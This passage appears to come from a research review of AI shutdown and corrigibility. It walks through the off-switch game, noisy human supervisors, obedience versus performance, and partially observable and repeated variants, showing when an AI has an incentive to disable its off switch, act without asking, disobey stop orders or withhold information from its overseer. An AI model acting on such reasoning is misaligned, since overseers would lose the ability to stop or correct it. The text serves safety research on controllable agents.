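Suppose someone has pressed the button and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the shutdown will fail. In its last moments, the agent can either shut down tidily, which is worth 1 if the shutdown works and 0 if it fails, or start a project worth 0 if the shutdown works and 100 if it fails. An ordinary agent weights these values by their probabilities, so it values tidying up at almost 1 and the project at 0.0001. The neutral agent adds the values without weighting them, gets 1 and 100, and starts the project.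 It would not give anything up to make the shutdown fail, but it acts as though failure were a serious possibility.

Cullen and her co-authors note that the fixed weights on different lengths need not be equal, so designers could give less weight to unlikely lengths. But pressing the button changes which lengths are likely, and weights chosen in advance don't adjust to that change.

Subagents are another weak point. In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, Thornley concedes that these preferences alone don't stop an agent from creating subagents if doing so looks good enough at every trajectory length. He expects the danger to be limited, because exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral. To make a different kind of agent, the agent would probably have to run a training process and solve its own alignment problem. It also wouldn't spend resources hiding the attempt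 to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice.

Decision theorists have long objected that others can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent is heading for a short trajectory with 3 coins. Someone offers to exchange it for a long one with 6, and then to exchange that for a short one with 2. The agent has no preference for or against either exchange. If it accepts or declines each offer at random with equal odds, one time in four it ends up with 2 coins in a short trajectory when it could have had 3. This is a simple money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards.

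An agent that plans ahead can avoid the loss. Its three possible results are a short trajectory with 3 coins, a long one with 6 and a short one with 2. It never plans for the 2-coin trajectory because the 3-coin one is better and just as long. DReST encourages this, since collecting 2 coins when 3 were available at the same length earns only two-thirds of the full reward before the multiplier is applied.

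An agent that doesn't plan ahead could instead follow a rule of never accepting anything worse than what it has already turned down. But once it has turned down the short trajectory with 3 coins, this rule makes it refuse the short trajectory with 2 coins and keep the long trajectory every time. By Thornley's behavioural definition, the agent now prefers a later shutdown to an earlier one. How often this would matter depends on how often an agent turns down a good early shutdown and later faces a worse one.

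## How the off-switch game works, and what human error does to it

Utility indifference and Thornley's neutrality both aim for an agent with no stake in whether anyone presses its button. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot does better if the human stops it when its plan is bad.

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which a human and an AI receive the same payoff but only the human knows what it depends on. The AI starts with a probability for each possibility and learns from what the human does. These games are attractive because the shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the AI a reason to learn, so nobody has to program either aim separately. This was already true of the original version, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

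*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant to produce answers that people rate highly. Rewarding single answers discourages the assistant from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game the AI can ask, but it needs a model of how people respond to benefit from the reply. In the off-switch game, whether the AI lets a person switch it off also depends heavily on that model.

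### Three moves

The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, announcing its plan and waiting for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Let U_a be the value of the action to the human, where switching the robot off has value 0. The human knows U_a, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

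| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would press the switch | Payoff if the human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U_a |

Write π(U_a) for the probability that the human lets an action of value U_a proceed. The incentive to defer is then

Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0).

The first part is the expected value of deferring, since an action the human stops contributes 0. The second part is the value of the robot's best alternative, either acting or switching itself off. The robot defers if Δ is positive.

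Suppose the robot has a plan that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If the human never makes a mistake, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human stops the plan whenever it is bad. The robot therefore gains Δ = 8 − 4 = 4 by deferring, so it does not disable its off switch.

### Why the robot defers to a rational human

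Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any belief the robot might have (Theorem 1). A rational human lets the action proceed if U_a is zero or more and stops it otherwise, so deferring always yields the larger of U_a and 0. Acting always yields U_a and switching off always yields 0, so neither can yield more than deferring. Since deferring is at least as good in every case, it is also at least as good on average, and Δ cannot be negative.

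If the robot thinks that both good and bad outcomes are possible, Δ is strictly positive, because deferring beats acting in the bad cases and beats switching off in the good ones. Δ equals the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (8 in the example) and the expected loss from the bad ones (4).

The argument is the same as for a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't lower a decision-maker's expected utility, because they can always ignore it. The robot learns from the human's decision whether U_a is positive or negative. An adviser who revealed this in advance would also raise the robot's expected utility from 4 to 8. Even if the robot is 99% sure that its plan is good, it still defers, because acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9.

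A switch that trips at random has no such value. Suppose lightning stops 40% of the robot's plans, good and bad alike. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, less than the 4 expected from acting at once. If a random switch lets the plan through with probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U_a]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U_a], the value of acting, so waiting can't beat the better of those two options. A robot that models the human as a random part of its surroundings will treat an order to stop in the same way. Theorem 1 requires that the human's choice depend on U_a and that the robot know this.

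The robot also needs some uncertainty about U_a to have an incentive to defer. If it is certain what U_a is, a rational human's decision gives it no new information and Δ is 0. The robot is then indifferent between deferring and its best alternative, so any chance of human error makes deferring the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, look for the answer elsewhere and then decide.

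### How many mistakes the robot will accept

Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e.

Deferring is worth more than acting, which is worth 4, only if the human's error rate e is below one third. For a robot that is 99% sure of its plan, deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e and acting is worth 9.7, so e must be below 0.2/10.1, or about 2%.

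| Probability that the plan is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect human | Δ with a perfect human | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

The robot's confidence matters because it affects what the robot concludes from an order to stop. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time and the plan has an 80% chance of being good. The human then correctly stops a bad plan in 18% of cases and mistakenly stops a good one in 8%. An order to stop therefore means the plan is probably bad. The robot's estimate of the plan's value falls from 4 to about −10.8, so it would choose to stop.

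If the plan has a 99% chance of being good and the human is as reliable as before, correct stops happen 0.9% of the time and mistaken ones 9.9% of the time, so eleven out of twelve orders to stop are mistakes. An order to stop is still evidence against the plan, but it lowers the plan's estimated value only from 9.7 to 7.5, so the robot does better without a working switch.

### The formula for a noisy human

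A flat error rate is crude, since people are more likely to slip when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" human, who lets an action proceed with probability

π(U_a) = 1/(1 + exp(−U_a/β)).

The number β measures how error-prone the human is. When β is near 0, the human is almost always right, and as β grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. With β = 10, the human wrongly stops an action worth +10 about 27% of the time and wrongly allows one worth −20 about 12% of the time.

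If the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution (a bell curve), Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- μ is the mean of the robot's belief, its best estimate of U_a, and |μ| is the size of that estimate regardless of sign.
- σ² is the variance of the belief, so a larger σ means a less certain robot.
- π′ is the slope of π. It measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action if the action gets slightly better. E[π′] is its average over the robot's belief.
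- C is a correction, meaning that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the human corrects the robot by stopping it, and if μ is negative, by letting it proceed. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction.

The proof uses a known identity for normal distributions, E[π(U_a) × U_a] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from μE[π] leaves −μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human stops the robot. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, and μE[π] is −|μ| times the probability that the human lets the robot proceed. In both cases, μE[π] minus the value of the best alternative is −|μ|Pr(C).

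The first term is what the robot gains because the human corrects bad guesses more often than good ones. The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random.

The plan in the running example has a mean value of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread gives these results:

| Human | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
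| Perfectly rational (β near 0) | 4.53 | 1.48 | 3.05 |
| β = 10 | 2.74 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| β = 20 | 1.65 | 1.82 | −0.17 |
| Coin toss (β unlimited) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Human error weakens the robot's incentive to ask in two ways. It makes the human's order a less reliable guide to the plan's value and, in this example, makes unnecessary corrections more common. By β = 20, the robot prefers to act without asking.

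People would sometimes want a robot to withhold its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do (σ is small and μ is positive), while the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly (β is large). Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, and the formula also favours withholding it. But σ and β are the car's own estimates, so a car that wrongly judged its adult passenger to be as error-prone as a toddler would withhold the switch from the adult too.

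### Over-cautious and careless supervisors

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, do without the normal distribution and the formula for noise. They model a human who makes mistakes as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal. With only two options, choosing wrongly is the same as choosing the option with the lower utility, so any mistake fits this description. The robot's decision then depends on five numbers:

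- p, the probability that the action is good
- g, the average value of a good action
- l, the average size of the loss from a bad one
- r, the probability that the human decides correctly about a good action
- s, the probability that the human decides correctly about a bad one.

Acting is worth p × g − (1 − p) × l. If the robot defers, it keeps only the good actions that the human allows, and suffers only the bad ones that the human misses, so deferring is worth

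p × r × g − (1 − p) × (1 − s) × l.

Subtracting one from the other, acting is better when

p × (1 − r) × g > (1 − p) × s × l.

On the left is the value of the good actions that the human would wrongly stop, and on the right the harm that the human would rightly prevent. (In the printed theorem, s appears where the proof correctly has 1 − s, and the printed condition for acting could never be met.)

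The two kinds of mistake affect the robot's choice differently. Acting on the plan that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2 has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If a nervous supervisor catches every bad plan but also stops 60% of the good ones, deferring is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so the robot acts. If a careless supervisor misses half the bad plans but never stops a good one, deferring is worth 8 − 2 = 6, so the robot defers. Deferring to someone who never stops a good plan is never worse than acting, however many bad plans get through. This is awkward for safety because the person in charge of a dangerous machine ought to be somewhat nervous.

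The five numbers are not always enough, although Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any pattern of error. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 19 with equal probability, and the human stops only those worth 1. Good actions are worth 10 on average and the human stops half of them, so the formula gives a loss of 5 per good action, but the real loss is 0.5. The formula works if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake, but for the noisily rational human it does. For any pattern of error, acting beats deferring when the actions the human would stop are good on average, which follows from the definition of Δ.

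### Learning the preferences from choices

So far the robot's belief about U_a has been given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that Wängberg's robot never learns what the human prefers, and that a person who minimises their own utility is a strange model of human error. In their version, the human first sends the robot a message consisting of choices the human has made, for instance between pairs of risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates the human's taste from these choices, then cooks a new recipe, keeps to the best one known so far, or defers to the human.

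The human is boundedly rational and judges the value of each recipe with some random error. They choose almost at random between two similar recipes but nearly always pick the better one when the difference is clear. The same errors affect the message and the final decision about whether to let the robot proceed.

| | Robot certain of the human's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
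| Boundedly rational human | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the information outweighs the errors |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference to an imperfect human, and the form of the human's errors also matters. In a second model, the human can't tell two recipes apart when their values differ by less than a certain amount, but otherwise chooses correctly. Deferring to this human is then worse, even for a robot with no uncertainty, only when the two recipes are nearly equal in value.

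Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 cases in which the robot received 30 noisy choices. They compared a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, with robots that used three methods of tracking their uncertainty. The robot with the single estimate never deferred. The other three made broadly similar decisions, even though some used much cruder approximations. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty.

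The advice is sound within the game, though the simulation illustrates the proof rather than testing it independently. The simulation also counts every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, but a robot that cooks a new risotto without asking may still have a working switch.

### Too much uncertainty

Designers could make a robot more likely to defer by giving it more uncertainty than the evidence supports, but this can lower the value of what the robot does. Suppose the human errs 40% of the time and the plan has an 80% chance of being good. Acting is worth 4 and deferring 3.2, so the robot should act. If the designers set the robot's estimate of that chance to two in three, it calculates that acting is worth nothing and deferring is worth 1.3, so it defers. Deferring actually yields 3.2 on average, 0.8 less than acting would have.

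Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a designer who sells robots to customers with varying preferences. Each customer gives the robot a noisy hint about U_a, and the designer can make the robot treat the hint as less reliable than it is. The average value to customers is highest when the robot's uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. If the designer makes the robot more uncertain than that, its incentive to defer keeps growing but its value to customers falls. The value falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from, because a robot that disregards what it knows about the customer will also propose the wrong action.

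In the simulation, however, the robots' designer knows the true distribution of customers' preferences. A designer who might be wrong about it could reasonably accept some loss of value in exchange for a robot that is easier to stop. The simulation measures that loss, but not the benefit of being able to stop the robot more easily when the designer is wrong.

### Obedience against performance

In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether to defer before it hears from the human, and once it has deferred, it cannot disobey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that hears an order before deciding whether to follow it. The robot receives a series of orders and uses all those so far to infer how much the human values various features of an action. Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it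 follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it expects compared with following every order.

The best such robot chooses the action with the highest expected value, given everything it has learned from the orders. Following the order is always one of its options, so it can't expect to do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human isn't, the robot gains by sometimes disobeying.

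In the running example, a blindly obedient robot gets a payoff of 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 when the human errs 10% of the time. A robot that recognised every mistake would get 8, so it can gain at most 1.2 by acting independently. If the human errs more often, the robot has more to gain, but it also takes longer to learn because the orders are noisier. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only correct orders.

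This is fine if the robot's model of the human is correct. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that mattered to the human. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a car whose model leaves out motion sickness may treat a passenger's repeated orders to slow down as mistakes. Adding irrelevant features made the robot obey more than it would have with the correct model, but it still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. Designers who aren't sure what matters to people should therefore include extra features rather than risk leaving out relevant ones.

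How a robot infers the human's preferences also affects its obedience. A robot can use the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of preferences that makes the human's orders most probable, without using any prior belief. This robot follows the first order it receives as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best one. No other robot that acts on an estimate of the human's preferences is more likely to obey a first order. Its choices also stay the same if it misjudges how error-prone the human is, unlike those of the theoretically optimal robot.

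Milli and colleagues turn this into a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are. For each one, it then checks whether it would have obeyed if it had estimated the human's preferences from that order alone. It should find that it would have obeyed nearly every time. If not, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. But the test can only detect gaps that make some orders look wrong under every set of preferences the robot can represent.

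### Repeated games and costly questions

The original game ends after one plan, so a robot that shuts down gives up nothing else. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to multiple rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible plans, one worth −5 to the human and the other +5, and the robot doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad plan, and the human tells it to shut off. If there were only one round, it would obey. With 99 rounds left, the robot correctly infers from the order that its first plan was bad, but it does better to ignore the order, sit out the rest of the round, and propose the other plan in the next one.

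The trouble is that the human can answer only "go ahead" or "shut off". Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the plan but lets the robot stay on. A rational human who wants to hear other proposals will now say "wait", so an order to shut off means that nothing else the robot could do is worth having. The robot then has no reason to stay on. But the human has a harder task than in the original game, because they must judge everything the robot might propose later as well as the current plan.

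People also find long plans harder to assess than single actions, so their error rate is likely to rise with plan length, and the robot will become less willing to defer. One remedy is for the robot to ask about one small step at a time. A reader of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* doubted that small steps are always easier to judge, giving the example of approving individual bits that an AI sends over the internet. A person can't tell from one bit what the whole message will do.

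Small steps also mean many questions, and each one takes up the human's time. If each question lowers the payoff by c, the robot asks only when Δ is greater than c. A robot that is 99% sure of the +10 plan has a Δ of 0.2 with a perfect human, so if c is 0.5, it goes ahead without asking. Freedman and Gleave think people would often prefer this. A household robot that asked whether to shut off before it picked up each mug would be safe but nearly useless. They are unsure whether to call a robot that skips such questions corrigible, since it acts without giving anyone a chance to object but still shuts down if told to.

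When asking reduces the payoff, the robot mostly stops asking about minor matters. If the 1% risk were a loss of 2,000 instead of 20, acting would be worth −10.1 and deferring 9.9, so the robot would accept the 0.5 loss from asking, provided it recognised the danger.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) works out when a warehouse robot should ask its operator before going ahead, if its sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. Going ahead would mean a loss of 840 if the operator cares about safety as much as the robot suspects. Asking means a loss of 100, so it is the better choice if the probability that the operator has those preferences is above 100/840, or about 12%. The robot's estimate is 50%. The calculation assumes that the operator, who can't see the damaged shelf, will understand the question as a warning.

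## When the AI knows more than the human or does not value learning

A warehouse robot may see that a shelf is about to collapse when its operator does not. The original off-switch game excludes such cases because the human in it knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and also knows what the robot's plan is worth. But shutdown matters most for AIs that have more sensors and compute faster than the people in charge of them, and these AIs are likely to know things those people don't.

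In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the human and the AI separate, partial observations of a randomly chosen state of the world. The moves are the same as in the original game, and the shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead.

The human is perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty, and both players know the rules. Garber and colleagues look for the best joint policy, which is the pair of strategies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

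### The file-deletion example

A woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
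|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the AI always asks, the woman must decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The four combinations are equally likely, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

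When the code is legacy, the human refuses to run it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and agrees on version 2.0, where it fails. The AI does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. According to Garber and colleagues, no other joint policy does as well. So the AI acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time, even though the two have the same payoff.

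Always asking does badly here only because the human can't tell from the question which code the AI has. If the AI could tell her, she would stop it in exactly the two bad combinations, and the payoff from always asking would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The payoff would also be 2 if she told the AI her version and let it decide alone.

### When one side knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI's observation adds nothing to what the human's reveals about the state, there is a best joint policy in which the AI always defers. This extends the original game's theorem about rational humans, because the human now needs to know only as much as the AI rather than everything. They also prove that if the human's observation adds nothing to the AI's, there is a best joint policy in which the AI never defers. Full communication has the same effect, because whoever receives the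 other's whole observation can safely make the decision.

One might expect deference to rise steadily between these extremes as the human learns more or the AI learns less. Garber and colleagues show that it need not. In a second version of the file example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
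|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the woman can see only the first digit of her version number. If it is 1, running the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The AI does best by asking every time, which gives a payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Suppose she can now see the whole version number. On version 1.1, running the code is worth (−2 + 3)/2 = 1/2 on average, so she now agrees there too and refuses only on version 1.0. This improves her answers about type B code but makes them worse for type A. Her refusal used to prevent both the loss of 2 on version 1.1 and the gain of 1 on version 1.0, and now it prevents only the gain. The AI therefore runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B, which is half as often as before. The payoff rises to 8/6, whereas it would be 7/6 if the AI still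 asked every time.

An AI with less information can also ask the human less often. In another example, an AI decides whether to fix all the bugs in a program, at the risk of adding new ones. A novice programmer always gains from this. An expert loses 4 if there are few bugs, loses 1 if there are some, and gains 2 if there are many. An AI that can tell the three cases apart asks unless there are many bugs, because then both kinds of programmer gain. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it does best to go ahead in both cases, since the gain of 2 is worth the expert's occasional loss of 1. It now asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

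Limited communication can have the same effect. Suppose the AI can find itself in any of three situations and may send the human a message before it acts. With no messages, its best policy may be to defer every time. With a different message for each situation, it can again defer every time. With only two messages, it may do best to use them for the two situations where mistakes are expensive and to act alone in the third. (With the payoffs printed in the paper, always deferring does equally well, if one message covers two situations. Slightly different payoffs in the third situation break the tie.)

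The AI may also defer less when the human can send fewer messages. In the paper's example, the AI defers in 8 of 20 equally likely cases when the human can send one of two messages, and in 4 when she can send none.

In all these examples, players who gain information or messages do at least as well as before. Garber and colleagues prove that this always holds for the best joint policy. Extra information makes new combinations of actions possible, and the best of these may involve either more or less deference.

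### Whether bypassing the human is a failure

*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the result as showing that private information can lead "even aligned agents to resist shutdown". "Resist" is a strong word for an assistant that runs some harmless code. Nothing has gone wrong by the game's own standard, because the AI raises the woman's expected payoff from 1 to 7/4. If she understood the game, she would agree to this policy in advance, and could give the AI standing permission to run legacy code.

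Garber and colleagues give two reasons for concern. First, it is useful to know when an AI has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. Second, the payoff may leave out things the person cares about. Being asked could be one of them, because the game gives an action the same payoff whether she approved it or the AI bypassed her. In the file example, bypassing her gains 3/4 overall, or 1.5 for each piece of legacy code. If she minds being bypassed by more than that, the AI should always ask, but the game cannot represent that preference.

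In practice, people also cannot tell from the outside whether an AI that bypasses them knows better or is mistaken, and the off switch exists for the case where it is mistaken.

An AI could also benefit from keeping people less informed. Garber and colleagues consider a human who draws no conclusions from being asked. The examples about version numbers and bugs still work with this human, since her choices stay the same. But extra information can now lower the payoff. In one example, it makes her refuse an action she used to allow, and the payoff drops from 1/2 to 1/3. An AI that could choose what to show her would have an incentive to show her less. Withholding information is harder to excuse than running legacy code, because it weakens her ability to judge anything the AI proposes.

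*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* shows formally that an agent in the same kind of game can satisfy the shutdown requirements and still leave the human worse off on average, or violate them and still benefit the human. In the design it proposes, the AI receives a separate reward for deferring, weighted heavily enough to exceed anything it could gain from the task. The AI therefore always asks, regardless of what each side knows or how often the human errs.

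If the AI in the file example could only ask, this rule would lower the payoff from 7/4 to 1. But the design also lets the AI send truthful messages, so it can say which code it has and then defer, for a payoff of 2. Putting deference first therefore loses little payoff when the AI can explain what it knows, and loses more when the explanation is too long or too technical for the person to follow. Under this rule, the AI defers because its designers reward it for deferring, rather than because it is uncertain about what people want, as in the original argument.

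It is unclear how often these problems would arise in practice. Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples are natural. Their results also describe the best joint policies, which are hard to compute in large games, so a trained AI might defer more or less than the theory predicts.

### An agent that would rather not ask

Garber and colleagues change what the AI knows but keep it an ideal reasoner. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions that ideal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare deferring to receiving free information, which can't lower a decision-maker's expected utility. I. J. Good's 1967 proof of that principle has conditions, and Neth asks whether AIs would meet them:

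- Learning is free, and changes neither the available options nor anyone's preferences.
- The agent maximises expected utility.
- The agent is certain that it will update its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

Neth sets the first condition aside but warns that an AI's proposals might change what people want. The AI could then have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

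The second condition fails for an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Evidence can mislead, and an agent that gives extra weight to this danger will sometimes turn down free information. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of such choices, risk-weighted expected utility, describes many people better than the standard theory does, she argues. Designers might want an AI to share this attitude to risk.

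A simple version of the rule starts with the worst outcome. It then adds each improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.4 and −20 with probability 0.6, and the human's answer is wrong 10% of the time. If the AI defers, it gets +10 with probability 0.36, −20 with probability 0.06, and 0 otherwise. The expected utility is 3.6 − 1.2 = 2.4, so an ordinary agent defers. The risk-weighted value is

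−20 + 0.94² × 20 + 0.36² × 10 ≈ −1.03,

so the cautious agent would rather not ask. However, it doesn't act at once either, because that has a risk-weighted value of −15.2. It switches itself off.

This weakens the objection. For a plan with one possible gain and one possible loss, whenever an expected utility maximiser would defer, an agent that overweights bad outcomes in this way either defers too or switches itself off without asking. Switching itself off more often makes the agent less useful but no harder to stop. The objection also depends on human error. If the human is always right, deferring is at least as good as acting in every case, so caution gives the agent no reason to avoid deferring.

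Neth argues that agents that use a range of probabilities when they lack the evidence for a single figure can also prefer not to learn. Neth accepts that it is reasonable to say designers shouldn't build such agents, but considers this restriction a significant drawback because many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want their AIs to be as well.

Neth's doubts about the third condition apply even to an expected utility maximiser. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a real AI could at best approximate it. An advanced AI would presumably also realise that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong. Neth argues that any chance of failure, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

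That argument shows that such situations exist, but not that they are common. The risk that an AI draws the opposite conclusion from the human's answer has the same effect as the risk of human error. The earlier robot, which was 99% sure of its plan, would therefore still ask if the chance of a mix-up were below about 2%. The worry disappears if the human's decision takes effect automatically, because the AI then doesn't have to draw a conclusion from it.

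### When listening is not deferring

Even an AI that meets all of Good's conditions may not learn what people actually prefer. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. There is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel, with an average value of 45, and a 10% chance that she wouldn't, with an average value of −5.

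If Alice's answer is always right, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If it is misleading with probability ε, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Once ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

Suppose ε is 2%. If Alice says no, the chance that she really dislikes the hotel rises from 10% to about 84%. But she would gain 45 on average if she likes it and lose only 5 on average if she doesn't, so Rob still values the booking at about 2.8 and would make it anyway. Listening to her and then deciding is worth 40, the same as not asking, while deferring is worth about 39.7. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which shows only that Rob has no reason to avoid hearing the answer, because deferring also takes away his option of overruling her.

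Neth gives several reasons why a person's answer might mislead the AI. The AI may mishear it, or the person may lie about their preferences, deceive themselves, or answer strategically. Designers could try to make the AI ignore these possibilities, but Neth doubts that such an AI would be much use, because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate model of human psychology.

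The calculation adds little to the original off-switch game paper, where human error could already make deferring a bad choice. Neth's more important argument concerns the AI's prior, the probabilities it starts with. Overruling Alice may be the right decision if Rob's prior is reasonable and her answers are unreliable, but the same reasoning can lead Rob badly astray if the prior is strange. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. Neth replies that they would have to specify the prior correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

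Neth also considers the objection that an AI might fail to defer only very rarely. Even a single failure could be a serious problem if its effects are irreversible. His example, also from Russell, is an AI that confidently carries out a plan to stop climate change and permanently turns the sky orange. He also sees no good reason to expect failures to be rare, since people often misreport their preferences.

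He concludes that strong assumptions about how an AI reasons allow useful safety proofs but may not hold for real AIs, while weaker assumptions cover more AIs but prove little. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", though designers may still find it useful to know which conditions make deference likely.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Neth's paper. Thorstad mentions it in a footnote as "pushback", but still treats the reasoning behind the off-switch game as a standard solution. He expects many agents to prefer to shut down when asked, because the request suggests that continuing could be catastrophic.

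Whether the AI should obey an order to stop also depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose an AI is 99.9% sure that its plan is good and expects 2% of answers to be misleading. It should stop if the possible loss is more than about twenty times the possible gain. A catastrophe would easily meet that condition if the AI recognised it as a catastrophe. A permanently orange sky would meet it only if the AI's model of human preferences counts that as a very large loss.

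## Wrong models of human values and the end of uncertainty

An order to stop can correct a robot only if the robot considers some possibility that would explain the order. In the off-switch game, that possibility is that the robot's plan is bad. But designers specify which possibilities the robot considers, and they can make mistakes. Carey studied such mistakes in the same small games he used to test utility indifference.

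### A sign error in the reward function

In each game, the human recommends an action at every step and the AI decides whether to take it. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the human, or a risky action whose value depends on a number θ. This number describes the human's preferences and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ, and the AI tries to infer it from the recommendations.

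The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ. There is a separate 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the AI calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The AI doesn't know that such an error is possible.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, real value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty AI values it | 2 | 54 |

A working AI takes the risky action only if it believes θ is probably 0. A faulty AI takes it whatever it believes about θ, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The AI is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of plays, and the loss of 50 in those plays lowers the human's average by 2.5. The other plays add at most 1.45, if the human gets 2 in the half of plays where θ is 0 and 1 in the 45% where θ is 1 and the AI works. The average is therefore at most −1.05, and the human would do better without the AI.

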